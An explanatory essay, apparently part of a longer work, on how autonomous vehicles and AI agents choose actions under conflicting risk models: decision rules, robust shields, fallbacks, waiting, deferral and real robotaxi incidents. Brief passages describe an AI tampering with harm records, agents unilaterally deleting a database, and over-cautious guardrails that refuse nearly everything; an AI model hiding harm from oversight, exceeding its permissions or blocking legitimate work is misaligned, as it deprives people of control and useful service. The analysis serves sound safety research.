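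A designer who finds the worst-case rule too pessimistic can soften it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule from the economist Leonid Hurwicz that takes a weighted average of each action's lowest and highest estimates, where the weight on the highest is the designer's chosen level of pessimism. Continuing then scores 25 + (35 × pessimism), the best score when pessimism is between about 27% and 71%. Another rule averages a best guess with the worst case, weighting the guess by the designer's confidence in it. If the best guess weights all the estimates equally, continuing scores best whenever that confidence is above 57%.

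Both rules depend on a weight that measurement can't provide. But continuing is the answer here across a wide range of weights, which is a better argument for it than any single choice of weight would be.

### An action that is safest under neither model

Whichever model is right, some other action is safer than continuing. It may seem irrational to choose an action that one knows is not the safest.

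A well-known case from the philosophers Donald Regan and Derek Parfit suggests otherwise. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane later made it central to a debate about the word "ought". Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Action | Deaths if the miners are in the first shaft | Deaths if they are in the second | Expected deaths |
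|---|---|---|---|
| Block the first shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block the second shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rescuers should block neither shaft, although they know that blocking one of them would save everybody. Blocking neither is certainly not the objectively safest action, but it is the safest on the evidence. So the fact that continuing is safest under neither model isn't a good objection to continuing.

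The mine case doesn't show that the shuttle should continue, however. The rescuers know that the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, but the shuttle has no such probabilities for its models. The probabilities matter because the rescuers should block a shaft if they are more than 90% sure that the miners are in it. At 95%, blocking it would mean only 0.5 expected deaths. All three rules also agree about the mine, but not about the shuttle: blocking neither shaft has the lowest average, the lowest worst case and the smallest maximum regret.

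### Rules that only eliminate options

Some rules don't try to name one best action. They discard the actions that the evidence counts against and permit the rest.

*E-admissibility*, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows a system to choose an action only if that action is best under at least one admitted probability. If the shuttle admits only models A and B, it may pull over or stop, but not continue.

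If the set also includes every mixture of the two models, E-admissibility now permits all three actions, because continuing has the lowest weighted average when model A's weight is between about 29% and 73%.

There is a good case for admitting the mixtures, because excluding them all would exclude every opinion except certainty. A weight of 60% on model A, for example, represents the opinion of someone who is 60% confident in it. If the rescuers at the mine admitted only "certainly the first shaft" and "certainly the second shaft", E-admissibility would rule out blocking neither, so they would have to block one and risk ten lives.

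*Maximality*, a more permissive rule from the statistician Peter Walley, rejects an action only if some single alternative beats it under every admitted probability. All three of the shuttle's actions pass, even without mixtures. But maximality can be too lenient. Suppose the shuttle had a different third action instead of continuing, with a risk of 49 under model A and 90 under model B. This action passes because stopping doesn't beat it under model A and pulling over doesn't beat it under model B. But tossing a coin between stopping and pulling over would have a lower risk under both models, 30 under A and 75 under B. With mixtures admitted, E-admissibility rejects the third action because it is not the best under any admitted probability.

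The most permissive rule compares only ranges, rejecting an action only if its lowest risk estimate is above another action's highest. In the earlier example of a road that may be icy, this rule permits the higher speed because the two ranges overlap, even though the higher speed triples the risk under every admitted probability. A program that stores only the lowest and highest estimates can't do better.

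Permissive rules can leave the system without an answer. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Defenders reply that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and a theory should reflect that. Their reply is reasonable for belief, but it doesn't help a shuttle in a live traffic lane decide what to do.

The shuttle therefore needs a second rule for choosing among the actions the first one permits. Levi proposed narrowing the E-admissible actions to those that best keep such actions open, then choosing the one whose worst possible *outcome* is least bad. The last step doesn't help here, because every action could end in a serious injury. But a shuttle that continues slowly can still stop or pull over a minute later, so the step about keeping options open might favour continuing.

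The order in which the shuttle applies the rules can change its choice. If it admits only the two models and applies E-admissibility first, it discards continuing and then stops under either the worst-case rule or the regret rule. If it applies the regret rule first, it continues.

### An option that nobody takes

Suppose the shuttle's planner finds a fourth action, reversing to the last junction. Its estimated risk is very high under model A (200) and very low under model B (5). The lowest available risk under model B falls from 50 to 5, so every other action's regret under that model rises by 45.

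| Action | Model A | Model B | Greatest regret before | Greatest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 50 | 50 | 40 | **45** |
| Pull over | 10 | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Continue slowly to the next exit | 25 | 60 | **15** | 55 |
| Reverse to the last junction | 200 | 5 | – | 190 |

Adding the option to reverse changes the regret rule's choice from continuing to stopping, even though the shuttle doesn't reverse and both models' estimates for stopping and continuing stay the same. Equal weighting still favours continuing, and the worst-case rule still favours stopping.

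"Safest" should describe the danger passengers face, so it shouldn't depend on an option that nobody takes. Passengers in a stopped shuttle face the same danger whether or not it could have reversed. The regret rule does account for missed chances, which may matter to a manager who will have to defend the decision afterwards. If model B is right, stopping and continuing both now miss a chance to cut the risk to 5.

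A new option can properly replace an old one as the safest, just as a new child at a nursery can become the tallest. But it seems wrong for a new option to change which of the old options is safest, since a new child doesn't change which of the others is tallest. Under the regret rule, a new option does something like this to the ranking of the shuttle's existing actions.

This is also a practical problem, because planners generate their own lists of options. Adding a few wild trajectories could change the choice between two sensible ones, especially if one model badly underestimates the risk of a wild one. Discarding dangerous options before calculating regret helps only partly. An absolute limit of 150 removes reversing and restores the choice of continuing, while a limit of 250 keeps reversing and leads to stopping, even though continuing and stopping are both far below either limit.

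Regret is a poor definition of "safest", but it may still be a useful tie-breaker when the list of options is short and fixed in advance.

### When the most alarming model is a bad one

The worst-case rule is very sensitive to which models the designer includes, although it doesn't depend on the menu of actions in this way. Suppose the designer adds model C, an old program with a poor record, which estimates 120 for stopping, 110 for pulling over and 130 for continuing. Model C has the highest estimate for every action, so the estimates from models A and B have no effect and the rule selects pulling over. A program that gave every action a risk of 1,000 would be even less useful, because all the actions would tie.

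One reply is to consider only models with enough evidence behind them. The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed giving each probability assignment a degree of reliability, discarding those below a threshold, and applying the worst-case rule to the rest. This would exclude model C if its poor record is known. But the choice can still change abruptly when a model's reliability moves slightly across the threshold, and somebody has to set that threshold.

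### Refusing two changes that are good together

Another objection concerns sequences of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and is about to be offered two bets, one after the other:

- The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails.
- The second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

If the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the average result of each bet could be anything from a $10 loss to a $15 gain. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit refusing each bet. But taking both guarantees a $5 profit, so refusing both looks foolish. Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of probabilities could forbid refusing both, and concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities.

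The same thing could happen with safety. Suppose engineers propose two changes to a shuttle's brakes. On ice, the first adds 10 injuries per 100,000 and the second prevents 15. On a dry road, the first prevents 15 and the second adds 10. Together they prevent 5 on either surface, but a system that applies the worst-case rule to each change separately will refuse both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga's argument fails at both steps. Several philosophers pointed out that some rules do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that such rules have strange consequences elsewhere, but that a reasonable rule may merely permit refusing both. Even if every decision rule for sets of probabilities were flawed, that wouldn't show that the evidence supports a precise figure.

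The practical remedy for a machine is to judge whole plans. Making neither change has a worst case of no difference, making either one alone has a worst case of 10 extra injuries, and making both has a worst case of 5 fewer injuries. The worst-case rule therefore recommends making both. After the first change, it still recommends the second, because that is the only way to avoid the possible 10 extra injuries. This works only if the system knows that the second change is coming. Without that knowledge, refusing the first change isn't foolish.

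### Evidence that widens the disagreement

New evidence can make a set of probabilities less precise, an effect called *dilation*. The usual example, from the philosopher Roger White, involves a painted coin, but a camera can also illustrate the effect.

An obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the road. The vehicle's camera reports "left", but somebody may have turned on a setting that mirrors the image, and the evidence leaves open any probability from 10% to 90% that this happened. The obstacle is on the left if the image is normal and on the right if it is mirrored. The probability that the obstacle is on the left was therefore exactly 50% before the report and is now anywhere from 10% to 90%. A report of "right" would have widened the probability to the same range.

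Under the worst-case rule, this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the vehicle is certain to crash if it passes on the obstacle's side, and has a 60% chance of crashing if it brakes. Before the report, passing on the left has a 50% risk, so the vehicle should pass. After either report, passing on either side has a worst case of 90%, so the vehicle brakes. The designer can predict this change before the camera reports anything. The vehicle therefore seems safer with its camera switched off, although free information never increases expected harm for someone who has precise probabilities and minimises that harm.

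Dilation is easier to understand if the set is imagined as a committee. When the camera reports "left", members who trust it become more confident that the obstacle is on the left, and members who suspect a mirrored image become more confident that it is on the right. Each member reasons correctly, but they disagree about what the report means. Unlike the range, the set also preserves which members favour which side. Those who trust the camera favour the left after a report of "left" and the right after a report of "right".

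So dilation seems to be a fair description of an ambiguous report, and the problem seems to be applying the worst-case rule again after each report. The plan "pass on the left, whatever the camera reports" has a 50% risk under every probability in the set. A system that chooses its plan before the report and keeps to it does better than one that chooses again afterwards. The drawback is that the designer must make the system follow a plan that, by the time it acts, would no longer be the best choice under its own rule.

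### Matching the form of uncertainty to the decision

A system doesn't always need a set of probabilities. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, works out which form of uncertainty is enough for which kind of decision:

| Situation | What the system needs | How it should choose |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the probabilities, and average harm matters | One probability for each possible situation | Lowest expected harm |
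| It knows the probabilities, and harm must stay below some level in, say, 95% of cases | A list of situations that has a 95% chance of including the real one | Best worst case on the list |
| It has only a ready-made prediction program | The program's probabilities, if they match actual frequencies | Lowest expected harm according to the program |
| It has limited data and makes no assumptions about the pattern behind them | A set of probabilities | Worst-case rule |
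| It has limited data and trusts a family of models | A probability for each model | Lowest average over the models |

Under the worst-case rule in the fourth row, if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, there is at most a 5% chance that the chosen action is riskier than its worst-case figure. When the set contains the true probabilities, the worst case over the set can't be lower than the true risk. A single estimate calculated from the data offers much less protection. Simeone shows that, with plenty of data, such an estimate understates the risk about half the time, even for an action fixed in advance.

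The shuttle's worst-case figure of 50 for stopping holds if model A, model B or any mixture of them is right. Otherwise the true figure could be worse, and the two models don't come with a 95% guarantee.

The worst-case rule can also favour choosing at random. Suppose that one model gives a risk of 10 for passing a lorry on the left and 100 for passing on the right, and another model gives the opposite. Either choice has a worst case of 100, but tossing a coin gives an expected risk of 55 under both models. Simeone notes that this conflicts with wanting a system to behave the same way each time. It also does little for a single vehicle, because once the coin has landed, the passengers still face a worst case of 100. It makes more sense for a fleet, where sending half the vehicles each way ensures that no more than about half are on the wrong side.

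### Shields for models with interval probabilities

The shields described earlier assume that the probabilities in their models are correct. A *robust* shield uses an interval for each probability, such as "between 10% and 30%", and blocks an action if the highest risk within those intervals exceeds the limit.

The width of an interval calculated from data depends a lot on the statistical method. Suppose a vehicle has tried a manoeuvre 1,000 times without crashing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard method, gives a 95% interval for the probability of a crash with an upper limit of about 4.3%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, another standard method, has an upper limit of about 0.37%. If the model contains 1,000 such probabilities and the designer wants to be 95% confident in all of them at once, the Clopper–Pearson limit rises to about 1%. These limits are large compared with the shuttle's risks.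 Even for a single probability, the vehicle would need about 7,400 attempts without a crash to bring the Clopper–Pearson limit below 50 in 100,000.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a robust shield from a fixed set of old records, for cases where letting a system experiment would be too dangerous. It uses Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity. If no action is within the limit, the shield permits the one that comes closest and any others that are nearly as good.

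They tested the shield on four simulated tasks, with 1,000 runs for each experiment. It helped most when records were scarce. In a version of Pac-Man, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored better than the *average* run without it, however many records the system had. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, a shielded agent with few records learned to avoid the holes but never reached its goal. With plenty of records, agents generally scored about the same with or without the shield.

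The shield designed by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limits the risk over a whole run. It gives the agent a budget of risk, and before each step the agent must divide that budget among the situations that might come next. Suppose the budget is 20%, and an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to an icy road. If the agent assigns a budget of 50% to the icy road, it can assign at most about 7% to the dry road, because in the worst case

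(0.3 × 50%) + (0.7 × 7%) ≈ 20%

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe and, under mild assumptions, that it permits every safe policy. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can be both safe and permissive, because the agent now has to declare its intentions. In the example with two branches and a 50% limit, the agent must decide before reaching either branch which one will get the whole allowance. The shield then has information about what the agent would have done on the other branch, which an ordinary shield lacks.

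In tests on three kinds of simulated task, the robust shield stayed within its limit. A shield that used single best estimates often broke the limit when it had a small or moderate number of records, although its agents often scored well. But when data were very scarce, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, so the proof supports the method more strongly than the tests do. The data also came from a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

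*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must learn the probabilities while they operate. It compares robust shields with *optimistic* ones, which use the lowest risk in the interval. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks it and an optimistic shield permits it.

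The robust shield was often safer, as one would expect, but not always. In a task where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99% of runs without a shield, but in only about 4% with the standard robust shield. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, however, the robust shield left about an 8% chance of an unsafe flight, and optimistic shields produced safer policies.

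The robust shield did worse there because it treated unfamiliar actions as dangerous. An action that the agent has rarely tried has a wide interval, so its worst case looks bad. The shield therefore kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found. Each trip narrowed the intervals along that route and made it look safer, while a better route remained untried. To reduce this problem, the researchers let the agent ignore the shield and act at random 5% of the time, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a vehicle carrying passengers.

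### Bounding harm with the more alarming theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to powerful AI systems, for which nobody can list every situation in advance. It proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action just before the system takes it and rejects the action if the risk is too high.

One thought experiment involves a committee of wise people whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which one. If the committee averages its members' estimates, it may underestimate the danger when the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate avoids this because the correct member's estimate can't exceed it.

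Real theories are not equally plausible, and there is always some far-fetched theory on which an action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider only theories that are reasonably probable given the evidence. They list the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the probabilities of all theories above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail then uses the highest risk among the theories that remain. Suppose the shuttle has three theories about pulling over:

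| Theory | Probability | Risk of pulling over, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 |
| B | 38% | 100 |
| C | 2% | 5,000 |

If α is 0.1, the guardrail drops theory C because its probability is below 10%, and uses a risk of 100. If α is 0.01, the guardrail keeps theory C and uses a risk of 5,000. The plain average is 144, so a figure meant to be cautious can be lower than the average if α is too large.

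If α is less than 5% of the true theory's starting probability, that theory is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying on the list permanently. For a starting probability of 2%, α must be below 0.001. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost any theory with a probability above 0.1%, and many harmless actions would look dangerous.

The paper tests the idea on a simulated gambling machine with ten possible actions. The machine explodes if a reward is too large, so the agent's interests conflict with safety. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward, while a large α led to frequent explosions. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories, and sometimes did worse, with both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method is better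 than averaging in practice, and the paper lists excessive caution as an open problem.

The approach has an advantage if a system could tamper with the evidence about harm. One theory might predict when harm *happens*, and another when somebody *records* it. Both fit the evidence equally well as long as the records are accurate, so experience can't show which one the system should use. Averaging their estimates would understate the risk of an action that hides harm from the records. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories and uses the higher risk estimate, so it can reject even the first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

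The guarantee holds only if the list includes the true theory. If a person is under a vehicle but none of the vehicle's theories includes that possibility, as in the robotaxi accident described earlier, even the most alarming theory will underestimate the risk of moving.

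## When should a system stop, wait or defer?

A shuttle in traffic has no way to do nothing while its risk estimates conflict. If it stops, it becomes an obstacle, and if its software sends no new command, it keeps rolling. Stopping in the lane has a risk of 50 in 100,000 under both models. If model A is right, that is five times the risk of pulling over.

A *fallback action*, such as stopping or asking a person, is what a system does when it can't establish that any other action is acceptable. Designers need to estimate its risk as they would for any other action, though they can easily treat it as harmless because they choose it in advance.

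### When stopping causes harm

When a driverless vehicle can't continue its trip, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a standstill. It gets there through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, such as braking in its lane or pulling over. "Minimal" is comparative, like "safest", so the remaining risk can still be high.

The Cruise robotaxi described earlier, which dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, was attempting a manoeuvre of this kind. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

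Two years later, the problem in the same city was stationary cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco instead counts almost 1,600 *stoppages*. One car can stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved.

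SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a person a request to confirm its choice first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were late, and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

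Asking remote staff for help is least reliable when many vehicles need it for the same reason. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 10. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. He also speculates that the cars may have rejected the remote staff's recommendations.

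Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began sending its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This may slightly raise the risk at each junction, but it should leave fewer cars stranded. The change seems sensible because the danger from one stopped car depends on how many others have stopped nearby.

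Smith has argued for four years that the standard for a minimal risk condition, which is otherwise purely comparative, should include a minimum requirement so that not every standstill qualifies. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that relies on a person to take over.

Driverless cars have continued to stop in bad places. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Floodwater stalled several more in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

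That month a Waymo car also became stranded on tram tracks in San Diego with the crossing gates down. It reversed through a gate to get clear, damaging it (The Machine Record, *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*). Breaking a gate is normally a bad idea, but waiting on the tracks for instructions would probably have been worse. As Waymo expands to more cities, its cars keep meeting situations for which they have no script (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026), and no single fallback will suit all of them.

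### Why people accept an emergency stop

People seem to regard braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it isn't the lowest-risk option. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with 1,638 participants (*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, 2019). Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?*, a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, gives the details.

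In the first experiment, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a driverless car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The researchers set the probability of hitting the pedestrian at 20%, 50% or 80%. They told some participants that the probability of hitting the bystander was 50%, and told others that the car couldn't estimate it.

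More than 85% of participants preferred staying in the lane when they knew the bystander's risk, and about 70% did when they didn't know it. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. Minimising risk would also recommend staying in that case, but participants still considered staying more acceptable than swerving when both risks were 50%. Their preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities, so most people weren't applying a fixed rule.

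In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's choice after learning what happened. If the car had stayed in its lane, a collision made no difference to their view of what it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40% favoured swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did when somebody was.

These results show what people will accept, which can differ from what is safe. A manufacturer worried about blame would have a reason to choose the emergency stop even where swerving would hurt fewer people. But *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues that swerving while braking is much riskier than a straight emergency stop. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to turn has less left for braking. An emergency stop also fits existing road law and doesn't require other drivers to expect unfamiliar behaviour.

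This is a good argument for braking hard when a collision is seconds away, but not for staying stopped in a traffic lane for the next 40 minutes.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Researchers who want AI systems to avoid side effects need an exact definition of inaction. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward that a system gets for its task:

score = task reward − weight × (difference between the actual state and the baseline state)

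The baseline here is a state of the world, and there are three usual choices:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began | To prevent changes that would have happened anyway |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | To undo the good it has done |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system had skipped its latest action | To leave harmful processes running once it has started them |

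Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the initial-inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a side effect and penalizes the robot for it. The robot can remove the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

The stepwise baseline removes the robot's incentive to put the vase back, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there.

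But the stepwise baseline fails for a car that accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. Once the car is moving, "doing nothing" means continuing at the same speed and hitting the pedestrian. The collision is part of the baseline, so the car gets no penalty for causing it and may get one for braking.

Designers can improve the stepwise baseline by predicting the later effects of each action. The car then gets a penalty for the predicted collision as soon as it accelerates. But it gets the same penalty whether or not it brakes later, so it still has no reason to brake.

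To discourage delayed harm, a designer has to give the system a reason to undo what it has set in motion, such as by braking after it has accelerated. But a system with a general reason to undo its effects will also undo good ones, such as by putting the vase back, because the penalty alone applies equally to both.

The designer can make the distinction with a better task reward. If the robot earns reward for every moment the vase is intact, not just for lifting it, then putting the vase back loses more reward than it saves in penalties. The designer can then use the initial-inaction baseline, which gives the car a reason to stop at the red light. This works only if the task reward covers all the good effects that the system should preserve.

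Even a perfect side-effect penalty would not make inaction safe, because it covers only harm that the system causes. If someone would have died without the system, a robot that stands by while they die has no side effects. Counting only the harm a system causes may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it does not measure the danger people are in.

### How much risk is it worth taking to find out?

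Sometimes a system can wait for better information. The rule is to wait if

added risk from the delay < (lowest expected risk now) − (expected risk after finding out)

If the shuttle gives its two models equal weight, its best action now is to continue slowly, with an expected risk of 42.5 in 100,000. Suppose a diagnostic test would show which model is right. The shuttle would then pull over if it is model A, with a risk of 10, or stop if it is model B, with a risk of 50. The average is 30, so the test is worth running if waiting for the result adds less than 12.5 to the risk. If driving with the faulty sensor adds 2 per second, the shuttle can wait about six seconds.

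Most tests are less reliable. Suppose the test identifies the right model 80% of the time. If it favours model A, pulling over has an expected risk of

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100) = 28

which is the lowest available. If it favours model B, stopping is best, at 50. The average is 39, so this test is worth only 3.5. A test that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because continuing would be the best action whatever the result. Information lowers risk only if it could change what the system does.

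The value of waiting also depends on the system's decision rule. Under the worst-case rule, even the perfect test doesn't help here, because the highest possible risk is 50 with or without it.

Options can also disappear during the wait. The hard shoulder may end, for example, or another vehicle may come up close behind. This table assumes a perfect test and one lost option:

| Option lost | Best action if A is right | Best action if B is right | Average risk | Most added risk worth accepting |
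|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pull over (10) | Stop (50) | 30 | 12.5 |
| Continue slowly | Pull over (10) | Stop (50) | 30 | 12.5 |
| Stop in lane | Pull over (10) | Continue (60) | 35 | 7.5 |
| Pull over | Continue (25) | Stop (50) | 37.5 | 5 |

Losing the chance to pull over does the most harm, while losing the chance to continue does none, even though continuing is the best action without the test. A designer should therefore base the decision deadline on the options that the test result might make valuable, which may not include the one that looks best before the test.

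A fixed time limit also keeps a system from waiting indefinitely. Suppose the test has a 20% chance of finishing in any given second, and each second still adds 2 to the risk. Waiting one more second is worthwhile because it has a 20% chance of lowering the risk by 12.5, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the 2 it adds. If the test doesn't finish, the calculation is the same a second later. So if the test has crashed and will never finish, a shuttle that recalculates every second without revising the 20% will keep waiting unless it has a time limit.

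### Act, ask or refuse

Robots that take spoken or written instructions face a similar choice. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible for the robot, or unsafe. The operator assigns a loss to each combination:

| | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
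|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

CATWAY estimates the probability of each condition and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear and 10% likely to be unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, and (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.1 for asking, so the robot should ask. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when it is at least about 95% likely to be clear, and refuse only when it is more than 60% likely to be unsafe.

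Derner also proves a version of the rule for waiting. If the probabilities are right, asking is best only when the answer reduces the expected loss by more than asking adds to it.

CATWAY estimates the probabilities by having a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, impossible and risky it is. A formula fitted to household instructions then combines the answers. Derner tested this on three small models, each with and without a reasoning step. On new household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when the same models chose an action in one word.

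CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, even after a scripted user insisted. But the one-word method carried out only one of them across all six versions of the models, so nearly all of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding less serious mistakes. CATWAY also made the robot less useful, because it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the one-word method, and asked more questions.

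A simpler version that used only the ten classifications shows how caution can make a robot safe but useless. With two of the six versions of the models, it never carried out a clear instruction. Even when all ten answers were "clear", the formula left enough probability on the other conditions that asking always had a lower expected loss than acting.

All these tests used written descriptions of scenes rather than moving robots. CATWAY also needs eleven answers from a model for each decision, so it suits a robot that is about to start a task better than one that must quickly avoid a collision.

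*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studies a game in which waiting can be deadly. Four agents are locked in a room and need a four-part password, of which each knows one part. In every round, an agent can pass, pay a coin to check another agent's part, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

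Three of the agents ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that sometimes made it give a wrong answer. Chen tested six models, all now superseded. In the games with scripted mistakes, these were the results for the models with the best and worst scores:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per game | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Survival rate | 84% | 44% |
| Share of deaths because nobody volunteered | 68% | 99% |
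| Share of deaths from a wrong password | 32% | 1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no deaths from accepting a wrong answer, but far more deaths overall. With the other four models, too, most deaths happened because nobody acted. This is partly due to the game's rules, under which every round of delay causes a death. If waiting did no harm and a wrong password killed everyone, frequent checking would look much better. The result therefore supports matching the amount of checking to the harm delay causes, as Chen recommends, rather than a general preference for quick decisions.

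### Two authorities, two orders

A system that defers also needs a rule for choosing whom to defer to. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with a crew of two were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the danger less than a minute before they would meet and told the Tupolev to descend.

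Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. These systems communicate with each other so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's crew obeyed their system, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated the order without knowing what the systems had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

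The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the automatic instructions or both had followed the controller. The automatic instructions would have moved the aircraft apart, and the controller's would have kept the Boeing level while the Tupolev passed more than 1,000 feet below. They collided because the Boeing's crew followed the automatic instructions while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller.

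German investigators found that the rules for choosing between conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since explicitly required pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite.

In the last few seconds before a possible collision, it is sensible for crews to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system over the controller, because the system measures the other aircraft directly and coordinates both manoeuvres, while the controller's information may be several seconds old. The system won't always be right, but much of the rule's value is that each crew can predict what the other will do. A driverless shuttle needs a similar rule for when a remote operator tells it to move and its own software tells it to stay. If only the operator or only the software detects a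 person under the shuttle, that one should be able to keep it from moving.

### When one mistaken agent is enough

Deferring to nobody has its own danger when several agents can each act alone. Suppose five AI agents have access to the same database, and deleting it would be harmful. Each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging the deletion as safe, and any of them can carry it out. The probability that at least one does is

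1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Every agent can be careful and well-meaning, but the group acts on its most optimistic member's judgement.

Requiring more approvals helps, but it can create the opposite problem. Suppose the agents are equally likely to misjudge a safe and useful action as harmful:

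| Approvals needed | Harmful action goes ahead | Useful action doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote is best if the two mistakes are about equally bad. If deleting the database would be a disaster and keeping it would be a small nuisance, all five voters should have to agree before it is deleted. In a vehicle, though, a veto can add risk because stopping has its own risks. If any of five monitors can stop the shuttle, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm per trip, 41% of trips will end in an unnecessary stop.

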